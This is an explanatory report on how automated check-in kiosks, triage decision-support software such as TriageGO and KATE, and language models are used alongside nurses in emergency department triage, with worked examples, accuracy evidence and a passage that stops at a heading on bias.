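# Human involvement in automated emergency check-in and triage

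## What is decided at an emergency department's front door, and what does "human in the loop" mean there?

Triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because patients often arrive faster than doctors can see them. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports more than 143 million emergency visits in the United States in 2018. In most departments, a nurse spends a few minutes with each patient and assigns an acuity level, a grade of urgency that usually runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

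Hospitals now use software to register patients and take their histories. Other programs, known as decision support, recommend an acuity level or an action and leave the decision to a clinician. Arguments about these tools often focus on whether there is a "human in the loop", a person who must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The phrase is hard to apply to triage as a whole because a single visit involves several decisions, and some of them hardly need a clinician.

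### From check-in to the first look

A hypothetical 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department one evening, sweating, and says he has indigestion. At check-in, a clerk or a touchscreen records who he is and why he came. Most of this work is clerical and needs no medical training, but its speed still matters to his safety because he can't join the queue for triage until he has checked in. For that reason, *Initial Assessment of Emergency Department Patients* (2017), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) that has since been replaced, recommended registration within five minutes of arrival.

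The man describes his chief complaint as "indigestion", so whoever reads the form next will think of his stomach. NHS England's *Guidance for emergency departments*, which replaced the college's document in 2022, defines the chief complaint as the patient's main problem "as initially assessed by a clinician". By that definition, a clerk or kiosk that picks his complaint from a list has already made a small clinical decision, even though the task looks clerical.

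The English guidance separates clerical from clinical work. Navigation, which means pointing people towards a service that may suit them, involves no clinical judgement. Streaming, which means choosing the service that should see the patient next, must be done by registered clinicians, and triage must be done by a clinician trained in the hospital's triage scale. Patients may use a digital streaming tool themselves if staff are on hand to help, but the clinical service remains accountable for the result. NHS England recognises that experienced receptionists often spot very sick people and fetch a colleague. It treats this as an extra safeguard, not a substitute for the clinician's assessment, which should happen within 15 minutes of arrival.

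The nurse's first look can take seconds. A patient's appearance, breathing, pulse and skin may be enough to show that he needs lifesaving treatment at once, and that treatment should not wait for a full set of vital signs. Otherwise the nurse takes a short history and measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation. Nurses have three to five minutes for all of this, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint policy, the American College of Emergency Physicians and the nurses' association ask hospitals to save triage time by limiting the first questions to ones that help set the patient's priority. General health screening can come afterwards.

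### The Emergency Severity Index

About 94% of US emergency departments grade patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that two emergency physicians devised in 1998. The nurse works through four decision points in order, but needs only the first one or two for the sickest patients.

Decision point A is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or a blood transfusion. If so, the patient is level 1. Tests do not count as interventions, so a stable patient with signs of a stroke is not level 1 just because he needs a brain scan quickly.

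At decision point B, the nurse judges whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress. Any of these can place the patient at level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association's examples include fever in a patient on chemotherapy, and chest pain that might come from an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, including a heart attack). If the pain score is 7 out of 10 or more, the nurse must consider level 2 but does not have to assign it. For example, someone with an injured limb and pain of 10 out of 10 can wait with ice and painkillers if nerves and blood vessels are intact, but someone with kidney stone pain should not wait.

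Patients who pass both of those points are presumably stable, and at decision point C the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource they will use before a doctor can discharge or admit them. A patient expected to need two or more kinds is level 3, one kind is level 4, and none is level 5. The nurse counts kinds of resource, so two blood tests are one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray are two. Tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions do not count as resources.

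At decision point D, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse should consider moving the patient up to level 2. The limits for children depend on age.

A computer could make that last comparison instantly, but two of the handbook's worked cases show why the limits don't decide the level by themselves. A 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102, just over the limit, but stays at level 3 because her other readings are normal. A 72-year-old woman with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite should move up to level 2 in case she has sepsis, because she takes steroids, which can blunt the body's response to infection. A nurse could easily dismiss her fast breathing and low oxygen, since both are unsurprising given her lung disease.

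### Level 2 or level 3?

The man with indigestion is awake, speaks in full sentences and has a strong pulse, so he is not a level 1. Two competent nurses could reach different decisions about him at decision point B.

One of the nurses notices that the patient is sweating and assigns level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association lists sweating among the aspects of a patient's appearance that can signal high risk. It also warns that patients with heart trouble may report nausea, weakness or fatigue instead of the classic chest pain, and that abdominal pain can start in the heart.

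The other nurse hears from him that the pain is 4 out of 10, it began after a heavy meal, he has had it before, and he hurried from the car park on a warm night. The nurse sees no high risk, expects him to need two resources (blood tests and an electrocardiogram, or ECG, which traces the heart's electrical activity), and assigns level 3. His heart rate is 96, his breathing rate 18 and his oxygen saturation 97%, so decision point D does not change the level. A heart rate of 96 is less reassuring if he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, but the nurse would have to know he takes it to recognize this.

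Level 2 seems to fit the scale better, because decision point B is about what could go wrong rather than the most likely explanation. An early ECG might settle the question. The association suggests doing one within ten minutes when chest pain is a concern, and an abnormal tracing makes the patient a level 2. But someone has to suspect a heart problem first, and the word on his check-in form points to a different cause.

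The ESI sets no waiting times, unlike the Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales, so how the assigned level affects a patient's wait depends on the hospital. In *Does Practice Match Protocol?*, Tsige, Nasir and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of patients triaged within ten minutes of each other at one New York hospital. In the 92 pairs that matched a level 2 patient with a level 3 patient, the median wait from triage until a doctor or other provider took the case was 35.5 minutes for level 2 and 60.5 minutes for level 3.

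The level also influences which part of the department a patient goes to. Level 3 patients in that hospital's "fast track" for simpler cases waited a median of 76 minutes, compared with 46 minutes in its acute area. A 3 might therefore add 25 minutes to the man's wait, or 40 if it also sends him to the fast track. A 2 would not guarantee that he is seen sooner, since in 32 of the 92 pairs the provider reached the level 3 patient first. The sample was small and came only from shifts when one of two physician authors was present, so the exact minutes will not carry over to other hospitals, but patients with more urgent levels probably have shorter waits there too. In a Spanish study, *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, the mean time to a physician's first note was 44 minutes at level II and 81 minutes at level V, and departments met their own target time for only 14.7%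 of level II patients.

Because of delays like these, colleagues sometimes press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient when there is no bed, even though a level 2 patient who has to wait is still level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association calls this practice dangerous.

### Waiting and reassessment

An acuity level describes a patient at one moment. The man's pain may fade over the next hour, or he may turn grey. If his condition changes before a doctor sees him, the ESI rules allow a nurse to make his level more urgent but not less, and the nurse must write down why.

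How often staff recheck a patient varies. *NHS* (Smyth, 2026), a British health minister's written answer to Parliament, left the timing of these checks to "local clinical decision making and governance". Crowding makes them harder. One nurse interviewed for *Assessments Under Pressure* described "a corridor of people sitting there who all need observations" and having to pick out the sickest. In the Spanish study, staff re-evaluated 21.7% of level I patients and 13.9% of level V patients. Rechecking level I patients more often makes sense if the levels are right, but a patient wrongly given a low-urgency level is in the group that staff recheck least.

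Reassessment can identify patients who have become more urgent while waiting. *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients* reports on 421 people who received two ESI ratings while waiting at a Thai internal medicine clinic. None was rated level 2 at first, but 26 were at the second rating. Overall, 27.1% of patients had become more urgent, as had 44.3% of the older patients. The rate could be quite different in an emergency waiting room, but the finding is a reason for hospitals to treat reassessment as a separate decision when they plan where to place staff.

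### Two errors and what they cost

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. Suppose 100 people arrive and 20 of them belong in level 1 or 2, the top two levels. A nurse puts 15 of those 20 in the top two levels and undertriages the other 5. The nurse also overtriages 12 of the remaining 80 patients by putting them in the top two levels. The nurse's sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients identified as urgent, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

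A more cautious nurse might catch 19 of the 20 and overtriage 32. Sensitivity rises to 95%, but the urgent queue grows from 27 people to 51. Rating everybody a 2 would bring sensitivity to 100% and make triage pointless. The cautious nurse undertriages 4 fewer people but overtriages 20 more, which is better overall if missing one patient does more harm than putting five people in the urgent queue needlessly.

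Undertriage harms one person, who may deteriorate unobserved. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) notes that it is linked to delayed critical care and a higher risk of death. Overtriage usually adds minutes to many people's waits. In a full department, however, one of those people may be having a heart attack, so no fixed weighting of the two errors suits every hospital on every night.

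To count triage errors, somebody must also decide who was "truly" urgent, usually from what happened later. *Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* cites sensitivities from 36% to 92% for various urgent conditions and notes that some patients become seriously ill only after triage. A later diagnosis can therefore make a reasonable rating look wrong.

### Where a person can stand

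When software can produce an acuity level, a hospital can involve a nurse in at least five ways. The last column assumes that the program gives the man with indigestion an acuity level of 3.

| Arrangement | Who sets the level | If the nurse does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse decides alone | The nurse, without seeing the software's level | He has no level yet |
| The nurse decides with advice | The nurse, after seeing a recommendation | He has no level yet |
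| The nurse approves each output | The software proposes, and the nurse confirms or changes it | The 3 has no effect yet |
| The nurse watches and can intervene | The software | He waits as a level 3 |
| The nurse is available on request | The software, unless somebody asks for help | He waits as a level 3 |

In the first three rows of the table, nothing happens to the patient until a person acts, which is what "human in the loop" means. In the fourth, "human on the loop", the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the fifth, the man, who thinks he has indigestion, may himself have to realise that something is wrong. An override is a clinician's decision to set aside the software's recommendation. It is possible in every arrangement where the nurse sees the software's output, but on the loop the nurse first has to notice the case among all the others.

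Hospitals can mix these roles within one visit. A touchscreen with staff available on request may be fine for taking a patient's name, while a nurse still sets the acuity level. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole department "in the loop" or "on the loop" without naming the step.

Professional bodies have so far kept to the upper rows for the acuity level. *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), the US nurses' position statement, accepts validated AI as support but says it cannot replace the judgement and "real-time involvement" of a competent triage clinician. That excludes a nurse who comes only when called, but it is less clear whether it excludes a nurse who watches a screen of software-assigned levels and so is in some sense involved in real time. NHS England's *The model emergency department* (2026) has senior nurses or other clinicians use digital tools as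 support at the front door, and describes AI for streaming and triage as still under evaluation. Mao and colleagues interviewed 18 Shanghai nurses in late 2025, ten of whom had used an intelligent triage system, and found them unsure where their work ended and the software's began.

A nurse's place in the table does not determine how much the nurse contributes, because people can rely on software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A nurse shows this bias if they would have given the sweating man a 2 but see a 3 on the screen and confirm it without another look. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs as well or better. It would lead a nurse to reject a correct 2 because it came from a program, even though they would have accepted the same advice from a colleague.

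## Which automated tools do hospitals use at check-in and triage, and how do they work?

Four kinds of tool automate part of the process that leads to an acuity level. Symptom checkers suggest where to seek care, often before the patient has left home. Self-service check-in records who has arrived. Automated history-taking tools ask about the complaint and may assign a provisional priority based on the answers. Triage decision support recommends an acuity level to the nurse. Many products combine several of these functions, so it is hard to tell from a product's name how much work it leaves to staff.

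### Before the patient arrives

NHS Digital's *NHS 111 online* describes a symptom checker that serves as a web alternative to the urgent advice phone line run by England's health service. The man with indigestion could have used it at home. He would answer questions about his symptoms, and the site would point him to a service. He would see the result himself and choose whether to follow it, so the patient is the person in the loop.

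A newer AI tool in the NHS App changes its questions according to the patient's earlier answers. It then either directs the patient to a service, such as a pharmacy or an emergency department, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. A clinician prioritises the case only on the second route. In a trial at one general practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. This is good for access, but it doesn't show whether the tool sent the right people to hospital. Stan (2026) reported in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that health leaders questioned the evidence base when the rollout began.

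Developers can make these tools safer by making them cautious. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and found that symptom checkers generally favour sensitivity, so they send more people to urgent care who don't need it. Some of these people then go to the emergency department.

### Kiosks that register patients and take a history

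A kiosk that only checks people in creates a record for reception staff but doesn't assess urgency, and the patient still waits for a nurse. Most of the British systems described here also ask about symptoms. One of the most common is eTriage, made by eConsult, which belongs to the health technology company Huma.

The patient enters registration details at a touchscreen kiosk and then answers clinical questions about the reason for the visit. At the hospitals covered by University Hospitals Birmingham's *eTriage* (2024), the answers generate a "provisional priority". Only walk-in patients use the kiosk, since ambulance patients arrive by another route. In Glasgow, according to NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Accident & Emergency*, staff monitor the answers continuously and a nurse or doctor still assesses every patient. The questionnaire collects the history that a triage nurse used to take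 after check-in. It is available only in English, and the reception desk stays open for anyone who can't or would rather not use it.

Many patients need the desk, or at least someone nearby to help. *Agreement and validity of electronic patient self-triage (eTriage)*, a study of two British hospitals, found that 26,757 of 43,788 adult patients (61%) used eTriage. Health Innovation Network South London's *Emergency department digital front door solutions* reports a figure of 67% at King's College Hospital in London, where over half of the patients had some help.

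eTriage can also stream patients, either to the emergency department or to an urgent treatment centre for less serious cases. In the same evaluation, the early set-up at King's shifted patients towards the emergency department until the hospital corrected it. An error in that direction mostly wastes time and space, but a shift the other way could have sent sick people to a centre less able to treat them. Staff also had to confirm the kiosk's triage, and this second check became a bottleneck.

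King's recorded a rise from 5% to 77% in the share of patients who had a first assessment within the 15-minute target. The change is hard to interpret because London hospitals differ in what they record as the initial assessment. If a completed questionnaire counts, a patient can be recorded as assessed before any nurse has seen them.

The health service's own kiosk tool can also send people away. NHS Digital's *Urgent care self-service* describes a process in which patients answer questions on a tablet, the system prioritises, redirects or schedules them, and clinicians receive the outcome at once and can act on it. A patient with a minor problem might leave for a pharmacy or come back later for an appointment. Unless the hospital adds an approval step, the clinician is a human on the loop and has to step in before the patient leaves.

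### How TriageGO produces a level

TriageGO is decision-support software for triage nurses. Researchers developed it at Johns Hopkins, a US university hospital. Hinson (2023), one of those researchers, reports that the hospital began using it in place of the Emergency Severity Index in 2017. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent description in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. Several of them work for Danaher, the parent of the company that sells TriageGO, so they know the mechanism well but also have an interest in its success.

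The nurse first collects the usual triage information. The program uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, chief complaint, active medical problems, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures).

It uses these to estimate three probabilities. The first is the risk of needing critical care, which Levin and colleagues define as dying in hospital or entering intensive care. The second is the risk of emergency surgery, meaning an operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes after the emergency department. The third is the chance of admission to hospital.

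*Machine learning based electronic triage* evaluated the original version, which used a random forest, on 172,726 past visits. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of questions such as "is the heart rate above 110?" Each tree gives an estimate based on the past patients who ended up on the same branch, and the program combines the estimates. The current product uses a model specific to each site.

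Thresholds then turn the probabilities into a triage level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the chance of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The cut-offs and probabilities below are invented, but the cut-offs have the same structure as the real ones.

| Invented rule, applied from the top | Recommended level |
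|---|---|
| Risk of critical care or of emergency surgery is 20% or more | 1 |
| Either of those risks is 5% or more | 2 |
| Chance of admission is 20% or more | 3 |
| Chance of admission is at least 5% but below 20% | 4 |
| Chance of admission is below 5% | 5 |

Suppose the program receives the man's age, his normal vital signs, a history of high blood pressure and the complaint "indigestion". It estimates a 2% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 24% chance of admission. Because neither of the first two risks reaches 5%, the program bases its recommendation on the chance of admission and recommends level 3. If the clerk had entered "chest pain" instead, the estimated risk of critical care might be 6%, and the program would recommend level 2 for the same man.

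The hospital could also move him to level 2 by lowering the cut-off from 5% to 2%, but this would also move up every other patient with a risk between 2% and 5%. A cautious nurse makes the same trade-off between undertriage and overtriage, but here somebody makes it in advance for all patients. Hinson writes that hospitals can adapt such algorithms to their patients, resources and "operational objectives". Some of the human judgement therefore goes into settings that the nurse at the desk may never see.

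Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language. The explanation comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. For example, suppose the average patient's risk of critical care is 2%, and an older patient with low oxygen has a risk of 9%. Age alone would raise the estimate from 2% to 4%, and low oxygen alone would raise it to 5%. Age therefore adds 2 points if the program counts it first and 4 points if it counts it second (from 5% to 9%), an average of 3. Oxygen adds 3 or 5 points, an average of 4. Together they account for the full 7-point difference. The program can then state the largest contributions in words, such as "low oxygen and age raised the risk."

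Such an explanation covers only the information behind the program's estimate, which doesn't include everything about the patient's condition. Sweating is not a listed input, so it can affect the man's level and the reasons on the screen only if somebody records it as part of the complaint. The nurse can see that he is sweating and is free to choose level 2 instead of the recommended level.

TriageGO levels also differ slightly in meaning from ESI levels. ESI separates levels 3, 4 and 5 by how many kinds of resource a patient will need, whereas TriageGO uses the chance of admission. Someone who needs a blood test and an X-ray but will almost certainly go home is a 3 under ESI but could be a 4 or 5 under TriageGO. This probably helps explain why three emergency departments assigned more patients to levels 4 and 5 after adopting it.

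These outcomes can also miss urgent cases. A person with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once but may recover and go home the same day, in which case the visit counts as a "no" on all three outcomes. A model trained only on those outcomes could rate similar patients too low, and the nurse would have to catch the error.

### Systems that work from text

KATE, another American tool, gives the nurse an ESI score directly. It uses the notes and data in the intake form and the patient's earlier record, if there is one. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* gives the example of a patient who reports a fever but does not mention their sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that makes a fever more dangerous. KATE can find the diagnosis in the record and flag it. At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, nurses make the final decision.

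Nine emergency departments in Shanghai have piloted a system with a similar division of labour. It takes vital signs automatically from the hospital's information system, so the nurse doesn't have to type them in. It analyses the chief complaint with natural language processing, software that turns ordinary sentences into information a program can use. A machine-learning model then uses both to recommend a triage level. Jiang, Kong and colleagues surveyed 162 nurses who had used the system for at least three months in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026).

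Because the system reads the complaint as text, it could help the man if he said "indigestion, and I've come out in a sweat" and somebody wrote down the whole sentence. Its designers based it on the five-level ESI, but it recommends one of four levels, so a Shanghai level III may not match an American level 3. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation and remains responsible for the final level. Doctors normally join only after triage. The system did not change its own rules during use, so a nurse's override would not by itself alter later recommendations.

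Developers train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text, and the models respond in text. A developer gives the model the patient's notes and instructions for using the triage scale, and the model writes an acuity level and, if asked, an explanation. It can also generate questions for the patient, such as whether the pain spreads to the arm, which a program with fixed inputs cannot do.

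That flexibility makes the output harder to adjust and check. A hospital can move TriageGO's numerical threshold, but to adjust a language model that only writes a level, someone has to reword the instructions or retrain the model and then test what changed. The reasons a language model writes may sound sensible without reflecting what produced the level, whereas Shapley values are calculated from the estimate they explain.

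The information a model receives also matters. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* used stored emergency records to test the model both with only the symptoms a member of the public might type and with a clinician's initial data added. The first setup resembles a symptom checker at home and the second decision support at the triage desk, so a good result in one is weak evidence about the other.

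### How widely hospitals use them in 2026

The tools that patients use before arrival reach the most people. People complete about 550,000 triages a month on NHS 111 online, while about 50,000 patients a month use the health service's own kiosk tool. The AI tool in the NHS App is at a much earlier stage. NHS England announced in July 2026 that the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028.

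A minority of British emergency departments routinely use kiosks to take patients' symptoms. Eighteen hospitals in England were using digital triage in June 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *A&E patients with non-urgent ailments may be told to come back later*. In *A&E eTriage*, Huma claims 24 live sites and more than 2.5 million patients for that product alone, but the sites include minor injury units and urgent treatment centres across the United Kingdom. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some sites twice.

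More hospitals are adopting these tools, though not all keep them. Five London trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) had installed them before a city-wide programme began in 2025, and four were still using them when Health Innovation Network South London reviewed their experience. NHS Lanarkshire (2025) announced Scotland's first eTriage rollout. Glasgow's largest hospital followed on 24 June 2026, and a second hospital in the region six days later (Digital Health, *NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde rolls out digital triage system*, 2026).

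Some American health systems have routinely used decision support for nurses for years. Besides Johns Hopkins, three emergency departments in one health system adopted TriageGO between 2021 and 2023. UMass Memorial began using KATE in two emergency departments in February 2023 and later extended it to its other three. The figure for total use comes mainly from a vendor. Beckman Coulter, which sells TriageGO, had claimed more than 1.4 million patient visits by about 2024. Even if all of these had been American visits in a single year, they would have been about 1% of the national total.

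Harden wrote in *AI in Emergency Medicine* in August 2026 that American emergency departments generally use AI to support clinicians, not to make medical decisions alone. The Shanghai system was still a pilot when Jiang and colleagues ran their survey in 2025.

Conversational AI is most advanced on the telephone, outside emergency care. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its locations. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the share of calls going directly to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot. The callers are the cancer centre's own patients, so the arrangement may not transfer to a waiting room full of people the hospital doesn't know.

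The evidence on language models that set acuity levels in emergency departments still comes largely from stored records. In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna advised that all AI triage tools should pass tests on new patients at several hospitals before routine use. Johns Hopkins had started using one nine years earlier.

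## Is the software more accurate than the triage nurse?

On stored records, prediction software usually identifies the patients who will need critical care better than nurses' triage levels do. It is much less certain that the software would do better with patients as they arrive, because most tests use finished records, usually written by nurses. Still, nurses often choose the wrong level, so even imperfect software could improve on their choices.

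### How often nurses choose the wrong level

The largest count of triage errors comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser Permanente Northern California's 21 emergency departments from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that compare each patient's ESI level with the care the patient later received. For example, a level 3 patient who later needed a ventilator counts as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counts as overtriaged. Clinicians then reviewed 200 records by hand and agreed with the rules 96% of the time.

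By these rules, nurses gave the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The undertriage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. The nurses' sensitivity for patients who needed a critical intervention was only 65.9%, so they first assigned about one in three of those patients to level 3 or below.

Some of these ratings look worse in hindsight than they were. In about 12,000 of the undertriage cases, a level 3 patient later received concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Some of these patients may have had normal blood sugar at triage, and the nurse could not have known it would fall later. But more than half were taking diabetes drugs that can cause low blood sugar, so a program that checks the medication list could have warned of the risk. Sax and colleagues considered about a third of the undertriage, or 1.1%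 of all visits, clinically meaningful. Their figures come from version 4 of the ESI, and today's rates may be lower because version 5 has clearer instructions.

Nurses seem to err more often with children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar rules to more than a million children's visits in northern California. Nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%, according to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* In a newer study of 74,564 visits by children with mental health or behavioural complaints, nurses overtriaged 57%. Nearly every such child gets a level 2, according to ALiEM's *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, which describes that study.

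How much undertriage delays treatment depends on what else the hospital does. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) followed 5,929 Kaiser patients who had a bleed around the brain, a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery) or a type of major heart attack that shows on an ECG. Nurses undertriaged 36.7% of them. Undertriaged patients with an aortic tear waited about 9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan and stayed 64 minutes longer in the department before moving to definitive care. Undertriaged patients with a brain bleed waited 33 minutes longer for an order for blood pressure drugs.

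For heart attacks, however, undertriage changed the time of the ECG order by less than a minute. All 21 departments have a protocol under which triage nurses start an ECG quickly, so the test did not depend on the triage level. That is encouraging for the man with indigestion only if the protocol covers complaints like his. Chest pain was not one of the first two complaints for about a fifth of the heart attack patients.

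### Ranking patients by risk

Studies of triage software usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the program gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later needed critical care than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A program that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1.

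Suppose a program gave risks of 9% and 3% to two patients who turned out to need critical care, and 4%, 2% and 1% to three who did not. Pairing each patient who needed critical care with each who did not makes six pairs. The program ranked the patient at 9% above all three who did not need critical care, and the patient at 3% above two of them. It therefore ranked five of the six pairs correctly and has an AUC of 0.83.

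A hospital can't run a triage desk on the AUC alone, because somebody still has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of 5% would miss the critically ill patient whose estimated risk was 3%. A cut-off of 3% would catch both critically ill patients but would also escalate the patient at 4%, who did not need it. The AUC is 0.83 with either cut-off, and it would stay the same if the program doubled all five risks, even if the new estimates were far too high.

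Ashour and El-Banna could combine only four of the 27 studies in their October 2026 review. The four were published between 2018 and 2021 and tested how well machine-learning models predict which adults will need critical care or deteriorate. The pooled AUC was 0.874. Results differed so much between studies that a model in a new hospital could plausibly have an AUC anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922.

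The results within each study are more useful for comparing the software with nurses than the pooled figure, which describes only the software. Conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797, and the software scored between 0.860 and 0.894. The software scored higher in all four studies, by an average of 0.098, which means it would rank about ten more pairs in every hundred correctly.

Part of that advantage probably comes from the scale rather than better judgement. Nurses choose from only five levels, and in the Kaiser study 61.4% of patients were level 3. Any two of those patients tie, and each tie earns half a point. A program that gives every patient a percentage rarely produces ties. A finer ranking is useful if the hospital orders its queue by percentage, but some of the benefit disappears if the program then sorts everyone into five levels.

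The choice of outcome also favours the software. Developers train a model to predict critical care and then test it on that outcome, whereas nurses assign levels for other reasons too. A patient in severe pain from a kidney stone may well deserve a level 2 but will rarely need intensive care, so a correct rating can lower the nurse's AUC.

Ashour and El-Banna judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in their review to have a low risk of bias. The most common problems were in the statistical analysis, and few developers had properly tested their models at other hospitals.

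### How many extra escalations for each case caught?

A hospital choosing a cut-off needs to know how many people it will move up the queue needlessly for each critically ill patient it catches. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and produce 45 to 120 more false escalations.

The reviewers modelled these effects from the sensitivity and specificity that some studies reported; nobody observed the effects in a hospital. Specificity is the share of patients without critical illness whom the tool leaves out of the urgent group. Where a study did not report the share of patients who were critically ill, the reviewers assumed one, typically between 5% and 10%.

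If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, the software causes 45 false escalations and catches 12 more patients, or 3.75 false escalations per extra patient caught. If the high ends belong together, it causes 120 and catches 38, or about 3.2 per extra patient. Both ratios are lower than that of the cautious nurse in the earlier example, who overtriaged five extra people for each extra patient caught. But the ends of the ranges may not match, so the ratio could be as high as 10 (120 false escalations for 12 patients) or as low as just over 1 (45 for 38).

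The assumed share of critically ill patients matters even more. If 5% of 10,000 patients are critically ill, catching 12 more of those 500 means raising sensitivity by 2.4 percentage points. In the Kaiser departments, only about 1.3% of patients went to intensive care. If only those patients count as critically ill, there are 130 of them in 10,000, and the same improvement in sensitivity would catch about 3 more, while the number of false escalations would hardly change, at about 47. The hospital would needlessly move roughly 15 people up the queue for each additional patient it caught, and the calculation leaves out any harm to the patients they overtake.

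### Language models on written cases

The four pooled studies are too old to include large language models, so the evidence on those comes from separate tests.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a system built around DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024. For each patient, the system retrieves relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits, which the model uses to assign one of five triage levels. In 80.2% of 236 triage notes from one Hong Kong hospital, the system assigned the level that senior nurses had agreed on. Without retrieval, the same model did so in 54.2%, so a language model's test results depend partly on the system built around it.

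Agreement with nurses can't show that software is better than nurses, so Wong and Wong also looked at what happened to 226 of the patients. They scored three types of error by likely harm. Placing a patient with a life-threatening condition in the non-urgent queue scored 5 points, but neither the nurses nor the software did this, so all the points in the comparison came from the other two types.

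| | Nurses at the time | System with retrieval | Same model without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients placed in the non-urgent queue (2 points each) | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Low-risk patients rated urgent or higher (1 point each) | 18 | 19 | 30 |
| Total points | 44 | 31 | 46 |
| Points per 100 patients | 19.5 | 13.7 | 20.4 |

The retrieval system did better because it left seven fewer urgent patients in the slow queue, although it overtriaged one more patient. With so few cases, its lower harm score could easily be due to chance. If the nurses and the system were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear 29% of the time (P = 0.29). The evidence is stronger for the reduction in undertriaged urgent patients alone (P = 0.02). This study does not establish that the system does less harm, though a larger one could well confirm it.

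Another 2026 study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), compared OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, with two senior physicians. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses for 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, using the patients' written records. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model.

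With only the information available at triage, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two physicians. By the time of admission, when the records contained much more information, the gaps had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the physicians at 78.9% and 69.7%.

This is good evidence that o1 could suggest diagnoses from sparse notes better than these two physicians. It is weaker evidence about triage, because nobody in the experiment assigned an acuity level. To give the sweating man a 2, a nurse only has to recognize that he might be having a heart attack. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to testing that skill when they used teaching cases to count how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones too dangerous to overlook, appeared in each list. An early version of the model, o1-preview, included a median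 of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians did.

Average accuracy can also hide that a model makes more errors for some groups of patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the researcher Wei Xing pointed out that the errors might cluster among older people, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms. The study did not analyse whether they did.

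The team first released this result in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). *Science* published it in April 2026 without the word "superhuman" in the title. Newer models would probably do better on the same cases, but they would still be suggesting diagnoses from text.

### Bias in nurses' ratings and in software

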